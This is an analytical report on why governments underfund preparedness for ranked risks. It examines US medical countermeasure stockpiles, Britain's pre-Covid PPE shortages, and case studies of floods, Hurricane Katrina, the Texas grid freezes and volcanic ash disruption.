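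The 2026 request also departs from the government's ranking. According to ASPR, official analyses put emerging respiratory diseases and antimicrobial resistance (microbes that survive the usual drugs) at the top. The estimates of need follow that order reasonably well, with $15.7 billion for pandemic influenza, the most for any single threat, and $4.5 billion for broad-spectrum antimicrobials. Under the request, however, funding for those antimicrobials would fall from about $1.07 billion in 2025 to $521 million in 2026, based on totals calculated from ASPR's tables. BARDA would get roughly $300 million for pandemic influenza, the same as the year before, although officials think it needs $4.8 billion the following year.

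ASPR's estimate includes $22.5 billion over five years for general-purpose programmes, which would help against both threats. Even so, pandemic influenza is a very clear example of "listed but not funded", because it is at the top of the list and officials have costed what they want to buy, but the request would cover a small fraction of the cost.

### Shelf life and replacement

Medical stock expires, so a stockpile has a running cost as well as a purchase price. If a government wants to keep *Q* doses that cost *p* each and last *L* years, it must spend *pQ*/*L* a year on replacements. For example, 10 million doses at $30 each cost $300 million to buy. If their shelf life is five years, replacements cost another $60 million a year for as long as the threat lasts. If the budget allows only $30 million a year, the usable stock will eventually fall to 5 million doses.

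A longer shelf life greatly reduces the cost of replacement. If the same doses lasted seven and a half years, replacing them would cost $40 million a year. This is one reason to pay for more stable versions of existing products, such as the freeze-dried smallpox vaccine that BARDA is buying. The FDA can also extend expiry dates in some circumstances.

Replacing existing stock leaves less money for new purchases. Stockpile officials told GAO that for many years they had used much of their appropriation to maintain existing stock, which left little for newly recommended products. In 2025, sustainment and operating costs accounted for $504 million of the stockpile's $980 million, according to ASPR's tables.

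BARDA's successes make this worse because each new product that enters the stockpile adds to replacement costs. The number of FDA approvals, licences and clearances for products BARDA supported rose from 86 in January 2024 to 110 in March 2026. ASPR lists thirteen products that have moved or will move to the stockpile's budget by 2029. They would cost $784 million in 2027, more than the $750 million requested for the entire stockpile in 2026. (ASPR's text puts the cost of moving and replenishing products at $854 million, but its table for 2025 to 2029 adds up to $2.8 billion.) If the stockpile's budget stays flat, officials will have to let some products lapse or hold less of them.

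### Rotation and products with one buyer

Rotating stock can reduce the waste. Under vendor-managed inventory, a supplier holds the government's stock and can sell older units to ordinary customers and replace them with new ones. This suits products that hospitals use anyway. Two of the stockpile's drugs for radiation injuries, Leukine and Neulasta, are also cancer medicines, so cancer patients can use them before they expire. But the government depends on the supplier's stock control and may not discover a problem until it asks for the goods.

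Rotation is much less useful for a product such as botulism antitoxin, because botulism is rare and hospitals buy very little of it. The manufacturer makes the antitoxin from the blood serum of a herd of horses, a process that ASPR described in 2024 as unsustainable. The stockpile's budget for the antitoxin was $62 million in 2025, the request for 2026 was $10 million, and officials want $67 million for 2027. Such uneven funding must make it difficult to maintain the factory and the herd.

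If orders stop, the manufacturer may close the production line and lay off the staff. ASPR warns that products without a commercial market may disappear, along with the public money spent developing them. A cut in the purchasing budget can therefore waste money that was properly spent several years earlier. With only one buyer and one seller, there is also no market price, so officials struggle to tell whether they are overpaying.

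### Reserved factory capacity

The government can't stockpile some products, such as a vaccine against a new strain of influenza, because nobody knows in advance exactly what they should contain. It can instead pay a manufacturer to keep equipment and trained staff ready, then order the vaccine once the strain is known. ASPR wants $4.6 billion over five years for influenza facilities and their upkeep, with the annual amount rising from $97 million in 2026 to $1.5 billion in 2027.

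If planners prepare for the wrong scenario, reserved manufacturing capacity is more useful than a stockpile, but the vaccine arrives later and the government pays for a factory that sits unused most of the time. It is also hard to check whether a factory can deliver the capacity it has promised. BARDA plans to pay for annual production runs that add doses to the stockpile and test whether the factories can switch to a new product. Without such tests, the government would probably discover that a factory couldn't switch only during a pandemic.

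Ebola shows why flexibility is worth paying for. The FDA has licensed vaccines and treatments only for the Zaire species of the virus, and those are the Ebola products due to enter the stockpile's budget. During an outbreak of the Bundibugyo species in 2026, BARDA was planning to start developing candidate products as part of the response. A complete, unexpired stock of Zaire vaccine could still be the wrong purchase if a different species causes the outbreak.

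### Getting products to patients

The official estimates mostly exclude costs after products leave the warehouse. ASPR left out distribution and dispensing in 2024 because their costs vary so much, and said in 2026 that future editions might include the country's readiness to receive and use the products. State and local health agencies do much of this work, partly with CDC grants. Since an executive order in March 2025, ASPR has also encouraged states to build their own stockpiles, which would each need money for storage and replacement.

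The system can work well on a small scale. In 2024 a man in Louisiana caught a rare form of anthrax that affects welders. CDC identified the toxin-producing bacteria within hours using a new laboratory method, the stockpile supplied an antibody treatment, and ASPR reports a good outcome. CDC's laboratory is the only one in the country that can measure the toxin in human blood that quickly. A large anthrax attack could produce thousands of patients who need the test in the same week.

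## Pandemics, ranked at the top and short of supplies

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived in early 2020, British officials consistently ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious civil emergency risk. They had a stockpile, a strategy and a programme of exercises for it, yet hospitals ran short of gowns, masks and aprons within weeks. This was partly because planners had prepared for a different disease, but the stockpile was also in poor condition even for influenza.

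### The ranking

When Matt Hancock became health secretary in July 2018, officials told him that pandemic influenza was the government's highest risk. They put its likelihood at 3% in any year and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024), its chair, the retired judge Heather Hallett, compares that scenario with the only other one that officials kept for infectious disease in humans. The 2017 figures below are from the public register, as reported in *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

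| Edition | Deaths, influenza pandemic | Deaths, emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 assessment | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 assessment | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2017 public register | 20,000–750,000 | Up to 100 |
| 2019 assessment | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials based the emerging-disease scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03, and in 2019 they assumed that basic contact tracing would contain such an outbreak. The register therefore included an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of an emerging disease, but no other pandemic. The scientific committee advising on the smaller scenario had warned that it could not estimate how likely or damaging such an outbreak would be, but the health department still used SARS as its only model. Hallett calls the lack of a non-influenza pandemic scenario a fundamental error, because SARS and a related disease, MERS, had already shown that a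 coronavirus pandemic was foreseeable.

Between 2008 and 2019, the UK's risk assessments also repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it and received only interim plans that two health agencies had written for their own use. Hallett is not satisfied that a UK-wide plan ever existed. Anyone who read the assessments would have thought one was already in place.

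The National Audit Office examined the main risk registers of 17 government departments from the second half of 2019. Although a pandemic was ranked as the top national risk, only the health department listed a pandemic or infectious disease specifically. Five others listed a broader risk that would include one, and the remaining 11 listed only possible consequences, such as staff sickness or a fall in income. Departments had no detailed plans for employment support schemes, for disruption to schools on the scale that followed, or for helping a large number of medically vulnerable people to stay at home.

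### The stockpile in early 2020

The UK government created its pandemic stockpile after the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. On expert advice, the health department designed it to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one wave of influenza, and to protect hospital staff treating patients with symptoms. Care homes, GPs and pharmacists were supposed to buy their own equipment. The stockpile held 400 million items in January 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020).

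None of the design assumptions held for Covid-19. The first wave lasted about six months, people without symptoms spread the virus, and staff outside hospitals needed protection too.

The stockpile was also well below its targets. Hallett found in *Module 5 Report* (2026) that England had 21.9% of its target for aprons and 24.4% for gloves in October 2019. By February 2020, after purchases and checks on old stock, the figures were 75% and 69%. Officials expected only 1.3 million of England's 3.8 million masks to be in date and usable by April. Wales had no in-date FFP3 masks, which fit tightly and filter out fine particles.

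The gowns are an example of how slowly the system bought supplies. An advisory committee recommended buying 20 million in June 2019. The board that oversaw the stockpile discussed the recommendation in October, and officials began the purchase in February 2020. Until then the stockpile had no gowns, except for a small number in Northern Ireland. Sir Christopher Wormald, the health department's most senior official at the time, told the Inquiry that this pace was not unusual.

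England kept its stock in one warehouse in Merseyside, which an NHS director described as "effectively a deep-freeze". Workers had to move whole pallets to distribution centres before anyone could make up deliveries for individual hospitals.

For further supplies, the government relied on contracts under which manufacturers would deliver equipment shortly before hospitals needed it. Officials checked every six months that the suppliers could do this, and activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers failed to deliver because demand rose everywhere at once, countries restricted exports, and production was heavily concentrated in China. The company that managed the contracts had no backup plan, and the health department had never asked it for one.

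On 19 March, Cabinet Office analysts expected England to run out of aprons and some types of mask in less than two weeks. By April, Scotland's central stores had less than a day's supply of long-sleeved gowns and FFP3 masks. Hancock had heard that British pandemic preparations were world-leading, and he learned the detailed condition of the stockpile only when he asked in February.

### What the exercises changed

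The UK had rehearsed for a pandemic several times. In 2007, more than 5,000 people took part in Exercise Winter Willow, which simulated a nationwide influenza pandemic. Exercise Cygnus, in 2016, also simulated an influenza pandemic and covered hospitals, social care and prisons. That year, the smaller Exercise Alice simulated a MERS outbreak in England.

These exercises did lead to some useful work. After Cygnus, the government set up a board to improve its readiness. The board's programme produced a draft law, a plan to expand social care capacity, and draft guidance on managing large numbers of deaths. Progress on other lessons was poor, as the findings of Hallett and the National Audit Office show.

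| Exercise | Lesson or follow-up work | Position in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Winter Willow (2007) | Coordinate continuity plans with partner organisations | 9 of 76 plans mostly or fully covered the loss of suppliers or partners |
| Cygnus (2016) | Draft emergency legislation | Became the basis of the Coronavirus Act |
| Cygnus (2016) | Consider whether staff can work from home | Many departments had no arrangements for doing so on a large scale |
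| Cygnus (2016) | Distribute protective equipment from more places | England's pandemic stock was in one warehouse |
| Alice (2016) | Write a briefing on South Korea's response to MERS | Never completed |

The 76 plans set out how departments and agencies would keep working during a pandemic. A cross-government team reviewed them in February and March 2020 and rated 82% as unable to meet the demands of a real incident. The same proportion had no satisfactory evidence of a test in the previous year.

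Some of the most important weaknesses never came up in an exercise. Hallett writes that Cygnus did not address whether supplies of protective equipment would continue, and that no British exercise before Covid-19 covered mass testing. The Cygnus report also gave false reassurance because it described the means of obtaining critical care equipment, such as ventilators, as "robust". In March 2020 the health service had access to 6,000 to 8,000 ventilators, while estimates of the ventilator beds needed ranged from 59,000 to 138,000. Those estimates were very uncertain, but officials also had no inventory of the existing machines.

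### Missing money and the wrong scenario

The evidence that Britain simply listed the risk of a pandemic without funding preparations for it is fairly weak. England was short of aprons and gloves, which staff would also have needed in an influenza pandemic, so the influenza scenario can't explain why those stocks were below target. But Hallett blames slow decisions and inattentive management by the health department and Public Health England, the agency that did the buying, and does not describe the Treasury turning down a request for aprons.

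The evidence for a shortage of staff is clearer. In March 2019, 56 of the 94 staff in the Cabinet Office's emergency planning team were preparing for Britain to leave the European Union without a deal. Officials postponed a pandemic influenza exercise planned for 2019–20 to free people for no-deal planning. The team's director told the Inquiry that the team did not realistically have the capacity to plan for several pandemic scenarios. Cost also influenced the design of the stockpile, because officials thought the delivery contracts were better value than storing more equipment.

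Planning for the wrong scenario probably did more damage than the missing stock. In February 2020 England had three-quarters of its target for aprons, so a full stock would have been a third larger. At the rate of use analysts expected in March, the extra aprons would probably have added only a few days' supply. Planners had expected the whole stock to last 15 weeks.

A bigger influenza budget would not have paid for mass testing either, because nobody had asked for it. Public Health England could test for new diseases and trace contacts when cases were few, but it had no plan for testing the population. During the pandemic, UK governments spent about £42 billion on key healthcare equipment, more than £25 billion of it through NHS Test and Trace. Testing equipment is hard to buy in advance because a new pathogen may need a different test, so useful preparation would have meant arranging laboratories,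 suppliers and a way to expand quickly.

The same applies to measures for slowing the disease. Planners took the illness and death in the influenza scenario as more or less given and concentrated on coping with them. Hancock called this a failure of "doctrine". Sir Christopher Whitty, England's chief medical officer, partly agreed. He believed the country had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but also needed a practical plan for when everything else failed.

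The National Audit Office saw no evidence that the government had agreed, before Covid-19, how much pandemic risk it was willing to accept. Without that decision, ministers could not judge how much to spend, or whether a 15-week stockpile was too large, about right or much too small.

### Buying during the pandemic

Between February and July 2020, the health department spent £12.5 billion on 32 billion items of protective equipment, according to City AM's *Price of body bags up 1310 per cent*. That is about 39p an item. Gareth Davies, the head of the National Audit Office, said higher prices alone had cost the taxpayer around £10 billion. At 2019 prices, the same order would have cost about £2.5 billion, or 8p an item.

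The price of respirator masks rose to about 2.7 times its 2019 level, and the price of body bags to about 14 times. NHS trusts in England had ordered £146 million of protective equipment in all of 2019.

Paying more did not bring the equipment quickly. Mohamoud (2020), in *Watchdog*, reports that only 2.6 billion items reached front-line organisations by the end of July. Much of the rest arrived after the worst shortages or was never used. Hallett says the UK's governments spent about £14.9 billion in total on protective equipment, of which almost £10 billion was wasted.

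The £10 billion of higher prices and the £10 billion of waste overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the loss. For example, an apron that officials bought at five times its old price and later threw away counts toward both figures. Better preparation would not have prevented all of this loss, because some overbuying is reasonable when nobody knows how long a pandemic will last and running out is worse than having too much.

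### In defence of the influenza plans

The influenza preparations were useful. Hospitals drew first on the stockpile, which met part of the demand for equipment while officials looked for more. Public Health England adapted its systems for monitoring seasonal influenza and a protocol for studying the first few hundred cases of a new infection. Expert groups on modelling and ethics already existed. Preparations for leaving the EU, which had taken staff away from pandemic planning, also left some departments with operations centres and people trained to run them.

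Influenza was a conventional choice. It had caused three pandemics in the twentieth century and another in 2009, and experts across the West considered it the greatest large-scale health threat. According to the National Audit Office, many other countries had also planned only for an influenza pandemic. Cabinet Office officials argued that a single detailed scenario makes planning easier, and that a government can't write a separate plan for every possible disease.

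That is a reasonable argument against hundreds of plans, but it doesn't justify having only one. Officials could have asked what they would need if people without symptoms spread the virus, or if no drug worked against it. The second question matters because preparations for influenza included a stock of antivirals, which had no equivalent for Covid-19.

A more serious objection is that stock can expire unused. Most protective equipment lasts 60 months from manufacture, so about a fifth of a full stock needs replacing every year. If England had held 5.2 billion items, twice the number that reached front-line organisations by July 2020, they would have cost about £400 million to buy at 8p each and £80 million a year to replace.

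If officials were right about a 3% yearly chance, a pandemic happens once every 33 years on average. Over that time, the country would have spent about £3 billion on equipment, plus storage costs. That is a lot for supplies that might never be used, but well below the £10 billion that higher prices cost in six months of 2020. The comparison somewhat overstates the savings from stockpiling, because the government would still have bought some equipment at pandemic prices, and money spent decades earlier could have earned a return or paid for other care.

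Rotating the stock through hospitals would have made it cheaper. At 8p an item, the £146 million that NHS trusts spent in 2019 would have bought nearly 1.9 billion items. At that rate, hospitals could in principle use more than 9 billion items over five years, enough to use up the 400 million in the stockpile before they expired. In practice, rotation works much better for gloves and aprons than for FFP3 masks, and it requires a warehouse from which staff can easily remove stock.

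There is also a case for spending less on any particular disaster. The Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK's official economic forecasts, noted in a 2021 report cited by the National Audit Office that a government has to balance investing in protection against specific risks with preserving its ability to borrow when something unexpected happens. The Treasury estimates that Covid-19 caused £385 billion of spending, including support for businesses, and no affordable stockpile would have prevented most of it. But in March 2020 the government could not immediately buy enough gowns with borrowed money, because too few were for sale.

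### The United States

The American Strategic National Stockpile had a different weakness. It began in 1999 as a defence against chemical and biological attacks, and much of its budget continued to go to preparing for them, even though federal officials knew about the danger of a pandemic. The national risk assessment of 2011 included a human pandemic among its natural hazards, and in January 2019 the intelligence agencies told Congress that the country would remain vulnerable to the next influenza pandemic.

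During the 2009 influenza pandemic, the stockpile sent out about 85 million N95 respirators, the American counterpart of the tight-fitting masks used in British hospitals. Officials did not replace most of them in the following decade. At an assumed price of 75 cents each, replacing all 85 million would have cost about $64 million, roughly an eighth of the stockpile's $522 million appropriation for 2013. Officials could have afforded this only by buying less of something else.

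GAO found that from 2015 to 2021, the health department committed nearly $5 billion of ordinary funding to medical countermeasures for the stockpile, mostly against anthrax and smallpox. In most years, Congress gave the stockpile at least what the president had requested, but the request was too small to cover both these countermeasures and a large reserve of masks. The shortage of respirators is therefore hard to blame on Congress alone.

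Favouring the medicines made some sense, because smallpox vaccine has almost no other buyer, whereas officials could hope to find masks on the open market in an emergency. But in a pandemic everyone tries to buy masks at once, so there may not be enough.

In 2020 and 2021, after the pandemic had begun, the health department committed $6.1 billion of Covid-19 relief funds to supplies for the stockpile, more than it had spent on countermeasures from ordinary appropriations in the previous five years combined. Most of the money paid for ventilators and protective equipment. Officials also added nasal swabs and other testing supplies, which the stockpile had never held.

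### France and Germany

Around 2010, France held roughly 1.7 billion masks, one of Europe's largest reserves. About a billion were surgical masks and the rest were respirators. The government later made employers, including hospitals, responsible for their own respirators, and let the central stock expire. In 2018, tests showed most of the old surgical masks no longer met the required standard. Officials ordered only about 100 million replacements, and when Covid-19 arrived, the state had a little over 100 million surgical masks for adults and almost no respirators.

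French planners had bought large quantities of equipment that would have worked against Covid-19. They lost most of it because it expired and because they decided to rely on hospitals without making sure the hospitals bought enough. A ministry that looked only at the original purchase would have thought the country very well protected.

Germany's scenario was more accurate. In January 2013 its parliament published a federal risk analysis of a pandemic caused by "Modi-SARS", an invented virus related to SARS. In the scenario, the virus spreads from Asia, returns in three waves over three years and kills at least 7.5 million people in Germany. The experts expected shortages of protective equipment and classed such an event as occurring once in 100 to 1,000 years.

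The analysis described a coronavirus pandemic seven years in advance, but it did not lead to a national reserve of masks. Germany had no such reserve in early 2020, and its hospitals had to compete with everyone else for masks. The German states and hospitals were responsible for most health preparations, and the scenario specified neither a quantity to buy nor a budget. The scenario was also far deadlier than Covid-19 proved to be, which may have made it seem remote.

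### Readiness in 2026

The UK government ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic simulation so far, on three days in September and October 2025. According to the ministerial statement *Pandemic Preparedness* (UK Parliament, 2025), every government department, the devolved governments, local responders and businesses took part, working through successive phases of a pandemic. The government expects to publish the full findings in winter 2026, so outsiders can't yet judge whether Pegasus tested the purchase and delivery of equipment more thoroughly than Cygnus did.

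In March, the UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* (2026) replaced the 2011 influenza strategy. It draws on early findings from Pegasus and sets out improvements to be made in England by 2030. Officials plan for a range of diseases, include adult social care in the stockpile arrangements, and intend to rotate stock through ordinary use. The strategy is not a response plan, and the government says it does not set out who would do what in a pandemic.

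The strategy comes with around £1 billion for health protection, which must also cover better testing and access to vaccines. Pulse's *Government to invest £1bn as part of pandemic readiness strategy* explains that the current spending review sets day-to-day budgets until 2028–29 and investment budgets until 2029–30. Later money depends on future reviews, so some of the improvements may be finished just as ministers have to decide whether to keep paying for the staff and supplies.

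The UK has also made progress outside the stockpile. The government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) records that Moderna has opened a vaccine factory at Harwell, in Oxfordshire, and that officials have a new system for real-time data on biological incidents. The factory makes mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign fairly quickly for a new pathogen, so it is useful in more scenarios than a stock of influenza drugs.

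The stockpile is better designed than it was in 2020. Since November 2022, England's planners have considered five ways a disease might spread, including by contact and by insects, and they keep the equipment in several accessible warehouses. But Hallett reports that stocks in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still below target in December 2024 and in June and September 2025, and that only Scotland was meeting its targets.

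Buying is still slow. In December 2024, adding a product to the stockpile took a year after a minister approved it, and in April 2025 gloves took a year to arrive after being ordered. The health department has not committed to replacing stock that is within three months of expiry. Hallett found that England's stockpile does not yet specifically follow the pandemic risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, and she recommends that officials weight it by the range and severity of those risks.

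## Why money followed the ranking for some hazards and not for others

Pandemic influenza stayed at the top of Britain's risk register for years while the stockpile against it fell below target, but English floods have had a large and growing budget. In the year before Hurricane Katrina, planning for New Orleans stalled over $15,000 of travel expenses. Power plants in Texas froze ten years after regulators warned their owners, and volcanic ash closed European airspace a year after British officials dropped that risk from their assessment. These cases are a reasonable but imperfect test of the usual explanations for underfunding.

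### UK flood defence

The UK Government lists flooding among the country's most significant risks, and about 6.3 million properties in England are in areas that could flood. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* includes a matrix from an earlier edition of the risk register, in which coastal and river flooding score 4 out of 5 for impact, compared with 5 for a pandemic.

Spending has largely matched that position. According to the National Audit Office's *Managing flood risk* (2020), capital funding for managing flooding and coastal erosion was £2.6 billion from 2015–16 to 2020–21. The Environment Agency, which runs the programme in England, completed more than 700 schemes, and the National Audit Office found it on track to protect 300,000 more homes within budget.

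The government then doubled the money to £5.2 billion for the six years to 2027. The National Audit Office's *Resilience to flooding* (2023) records that the agency dropped 500 of its 2,000 planned projects and cut its forecast of better-protected properties from 336,000 to 200,000. The agency attributed between half and two-thirds of the reduction to inflation. Defra, the environment department, also blamed delays during the pandemic in its *Coverage of NAO report on resilience to flooding* (2023), and said that defences had protected more than 100,000 properties in the recent storms.

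The first programme's budget works out at about £8,700 per home, and the second's at £26,000 per property. The comparison is rough, because prices rose and some of the money pays for other things. Still, the agency expects to protect about a third fewer buildings with twice the money. A finance ministry that checked only whether spending had followed the ranking would have missed how much less protection each pound was expected to buy.

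### New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina

In September 1998, Hurricane Georges turned away from New Orleans at the last moment. Louisiana's emergency planners took this as a warning, and in August 2000 they asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to pay for a plan to respond to a catastrophic hurricane. FEMA did not reply at the time.

According to *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' report on Katrina, a new FEMA director supported the idea in 2001, and the agency paid a contractor $97,000 to gather information. The project then stopped and started for a year because of budget problems, arguments about its scope and the transfer of FEMA staff to homeland security work.

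FEMA approved money for the plan itself in March 2004, and officials had to spend it by the end of September. That left too little time to write the plan and then test it in an exercise, which is the normal order, so planners held the exercise first and used it to write the plan. FEMA also thought the original proposal was too expensive, so Louisiana cut six of the fourteen topics, including evacuation before the storm, which other plans already covered.

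More than 300 people took part in the Hurricane Pam exercise in July 2004. In the scenario, a slow-moving hurricane floods the city, kills 67,000 people and leaves 200,000 to 300,000 in need of evacuation. The participants produced a 120-page draft plan within weeks. A follow-up session planned for September was delayed because FEMA could not find the $15,000 for travel.

The first follow-up workshop finally took place in late July 2005. Participants wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in position 50 hours before landfall, and judged their transport planning less than 10% complete. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

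According to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Hurricane Katrina* (2006), more than 1,500 people died. Rescue teams saved thousands by taking them to dry ground, as the Pam plan suggested, but many then waited there for days without food, water or transport. Better evacuation planning could not have prevented the failure of the city's levees and floodwalls.

The exercise was useful. FEMA staff used the drafts during the response, including a design for medical screening centres. The contractor's chief executive, who had an interest in saying so, told senators that the work had saved lives, but the committee also found that Pam had improved the response. By late August 2005, FEMA had committed about $1.5 million to the exercise, or $22 for each death in the scenario.

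### Texas power plants

A cold spell in February 2011 caused outages or reduced output at 210 generating units in Texas, and the grid operator imposed rolling blackouts that affected about 3.2 million customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found in their *Report on Outages and Curtailments During the Southwest Cold Weather Event* (2011) that Texas regulators had recommended winter protection after a similar freeze in 1989 but had not required it, and that plant owners had let it lapse. Many of the units that failed in 1989 failed again in 2011.

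The investigators recommended fairly ordinary measures, such as insulation, heating for exposed pipes and regular inspections before winter. Texas collected reports on what owners were doing but did not require plants to keep working down to a specified temperature.

In February 2021, during a longer and colder freeze, the operator cut up to 20,000 megawatts of demand, five times as much as in 2011. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for days, and state health officials later counted 246 deaths. The same two national bodies attributed about 44% of the unplanned outages to freezing and 31% to fuel problems, mostly with natural gas. Four months after the blackouts, Texas passed a law requiring winter protection for power plants and parts of the gas supply.

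### Volcanic ash

Ash from the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull reached British airspace in April 2010. The Department for Transport's *Volcanic eruptions* (2025) reports about 100,000 cancelled flights and 10 million affected travellers over eight days. Airlines worldwide lost £130 million a day, according to an industry estimate quoted by the University of Reading (2021).

A parliamentary committee found that British officials had removed the risk of natural hazards disrupting aviation from their classified assessment in 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). The Geological Society wrote in its *Submission to House of Commons Science and Technology Committee* (2010) that the danger of ash to aircraft was well known before the eruption.

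Regulators mainly lacked an agreed figure for how much ash an engine could safely take in, so preparing would not have required a stockpile. The available guidance was to avoid visible ash, so airspace stayed closed while engineers worked out a limit. They agreed new rules within about a week, and flights resumed on 20 April.

Funding for ash monitoring came after the eruption. The next edition of the public register added entries for volcanoes and severe space weather (UK Government, *Summary of Changes to the National Risk Register January 2011 Edition*). From the start of 2012, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, had an aircraft ready to measure ash (Kent, 2015, *Modification and Operation of a Comprehensively Instrumented Light Aircraft for Volcanic Ash*). It also installed ten laser sensors on the ground as part of a £3 million project (CIO, *UK installs LiDAR network to detect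 volcanic ash in the sky*).

Airlines paid for the aircraft through charges on flights. When Covid-19 grounded most flights, the Met Office lost that income and did not renew the contract. In a written answer published by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that ground sensors and satellites had improved since 2010 and that work on a replacement had begun.

### Comparing the explanations

In the table, "supports" means that the case turned out as the explanation predicts, and this includes floods, where the money did arrive.

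| Explanation | UK floods | New Orleans | Texas | Volcanic ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters reward relief more than preparedness | Contradicts | Weakly supports | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Frequent events keep budgets alive | Supports | Contradicts | Weakly supports | Supports |
| No single body owns the risk | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| The payer is not the one protected | Contradicts | Mixed | Mixed | Contradicts |
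| Budgets run for fewer years than the risk | Supports | Supports | Little bearing | Little bearing |
| Attention rises after a disaster and fades | Little bearing | Supports | Supports | Mixed |

### Voters and disaster relief

The best-known political explanation is that governments neglect preparedness because voters do not reward it. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this by comparing American counties across the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. After accounting for the damage each county had suffered from natural disasters, they found that the president's party gained votes from federal spending on relief but not on preparedness.

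They also estimated that $1 of preparedness spending prevented about $15 in future damage. On those figures, voters were giving politicians a reason to choose the much worse investment.

The $15 figure is uncertain because nobody assigned the money at random. Counties that obtain preparedness grants may be better run in other ways, which would also reduce their damage. The figure is also an average for American natural disasters at a time when preparedness budgets were small. The best projects may have come first, so a government that spent ten times as much would probably get a lower return on the extra money.

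Later researchers have questioned the claim that voters are indifferent. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found more public interest in funding preparedness than legislators usually assume. They suggest that politicians could use this support to improve their chances of re-election.

These findings can both be right. A voter may sincerely tell a researcher that preparedness matters but not notice when the county's emergency office receives a grant. A relief payment is much easier to notice. If this explains the findings, politicians would gain more from preparedness spending that voters could see.

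Flood defence fits that idea fairly well. A flood wall is visible and belongs to a particular town, so the local MP can take credit for it, and British governments have kept paying for them. In New Orleans, the missing $15,000 was too small for voters to notice. The lack of a political reward may explain why no senior official protected the project, but it cannot explain why an agency as large as FEMA could not find the money. In Texas, most of the required spending was private. Officials had removed volcanic ash from the ranking before the question of money arose.

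### Frequency and attention

Parts of England flood in most years, which regularly lets the Environment Agency explain why it needs its budget and keeps engineers and contractors employed. Frequent disasters may sustain spending more through such institutions than through public opinion, since Americans in areas prone to fires and hurricanes are no more willing than others to support preparedness spending.

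Ash clouds are much rarer. The Department for Transport cites a 20% chance that an eruption will send ash over northern Europe in any ten-year period, which works out at about once every 45 years. An official could easily spend a career in emergency planning without seeing one.

New Orleans is a difficult case for this explanation, because hurricanes are common on the Gulf Coast. But frequent storms mostly sustained the government's routine response, which was to send federal officials afterwards with money for repairs. That routine was little help when a storm flooded the city and disabled the local emergency services. Frequent events seem to sustain funding for the usual version of a hazard, while preparations for the catastrophic version still have to compete for funds.

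Attention to one disaster can also take resources from another. After the attacks of September 2001, the American government concentrated on terrorism, and only two of more than 200 homeland security exercises in 2004 were hurricane drills (PBS, 2006). The director of FEMA became interested in catastrophic planning after the Asian tsunami that December. Sir Mark Walport, a former government chief scientific adviser, told the UK Parliament that governments were generally better at managing the last emergency than the next one, and that after floods he had struggled to persuade people to invest in protection against drought.

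Hurricane Katrina led to improvements in preparedness. In 2008, New Orleans carried out its first successful city-assisted evacuation, before Hurricane Gustav, according to *FEMA failures in Katrina aftermath serve as stark warning*, by the local news organisation The Lens. The Lens also reports that FEMA has lost many staff and faces proposed funding cuts, which could undo some of that progress.

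Preparations have lasted better when somebody was obliged to continue them. In Texas, voluntary winter protection lapsed after 1989. The ash-measuring aircraft depended on a contract and a stream of income, and it was no longer available once the income stopped. But in November 2025, fifteen years after the Icelandic eruption, the Met Office started a more detailed ash forecast because international aviation rules required one. The Met Office's *Clearing the air* (2025) estimates that a repeat of the 2010 eruption would now cause half the disruption, though this is the forecast provider's own estimate.

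### Ownership and payment

In all four cases, the funding fits how clearly responsibility was assigned. The Environment Agency runs England's flood programme and has to account for its results. In Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011), Andrew Miller, who chaired the parliamentary inquiry, said he could find nobody who admitted responsibility for removing the ash risk in 2009. When MPs asked the former transport secretary, Lord Adonis, why the country had been so unprepared, he told them to ask the Civil Aviation Authority, according to SASIG (2010).

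In New Orleans, city, state and federal officials all knew they would need buses, and none of them followed through. In Texas, one state commission regulated power plants and another regulated natural gas. A plant owner could insulate every pipe and still have no fuel because a gas well had frozen.

One weakness of this explanation is that almost every large risk involves several organisations. Even English flood defence does, since councils handle much of the surface water. Having a named owner also doesn't guarantee adequate preparation. Britain's health department clearly owned the pandemic risk and still ran short of aprons.

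Who pays seems to matter less than one might expect. Taxpayers across England fund defences for the minority whose homes could flood. Airlines were paying for the ash aircraft and stood to gain most from it, yet their payments were unreliable because they came from the flights that Covid-19 stopped. Louisiana's residents had the most to lose from a hurricane, and the Senate committee thought the state should have considered filling the federal gaps itself. The state evidently found it easier to wait for the federal agency that was expected to pay.

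Texas's electricity market was supposed to reward plants that could run when others failed. In February 2021, the wholesale price stayed close to its cap of $9,000 per megawatt-hour for about four days. A 100-megawatt plant that ran for 72 hours at that price would have taken in nearly $65 million before fuel costs, which were also extremely high.

So plant owners had a reason to prepare. But that income might arrive once in a decade or not at all, and an owner deciding whether to pay for insulation this year could reasonably doubt it would come. A working plant also prevents harm that never appears in its accounts, such as burst pipes and deaths in cold houses. The owners' incentive was smaller than the benefit to everyone else, which is a good argument for a compulsory standard.

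### Short budgets

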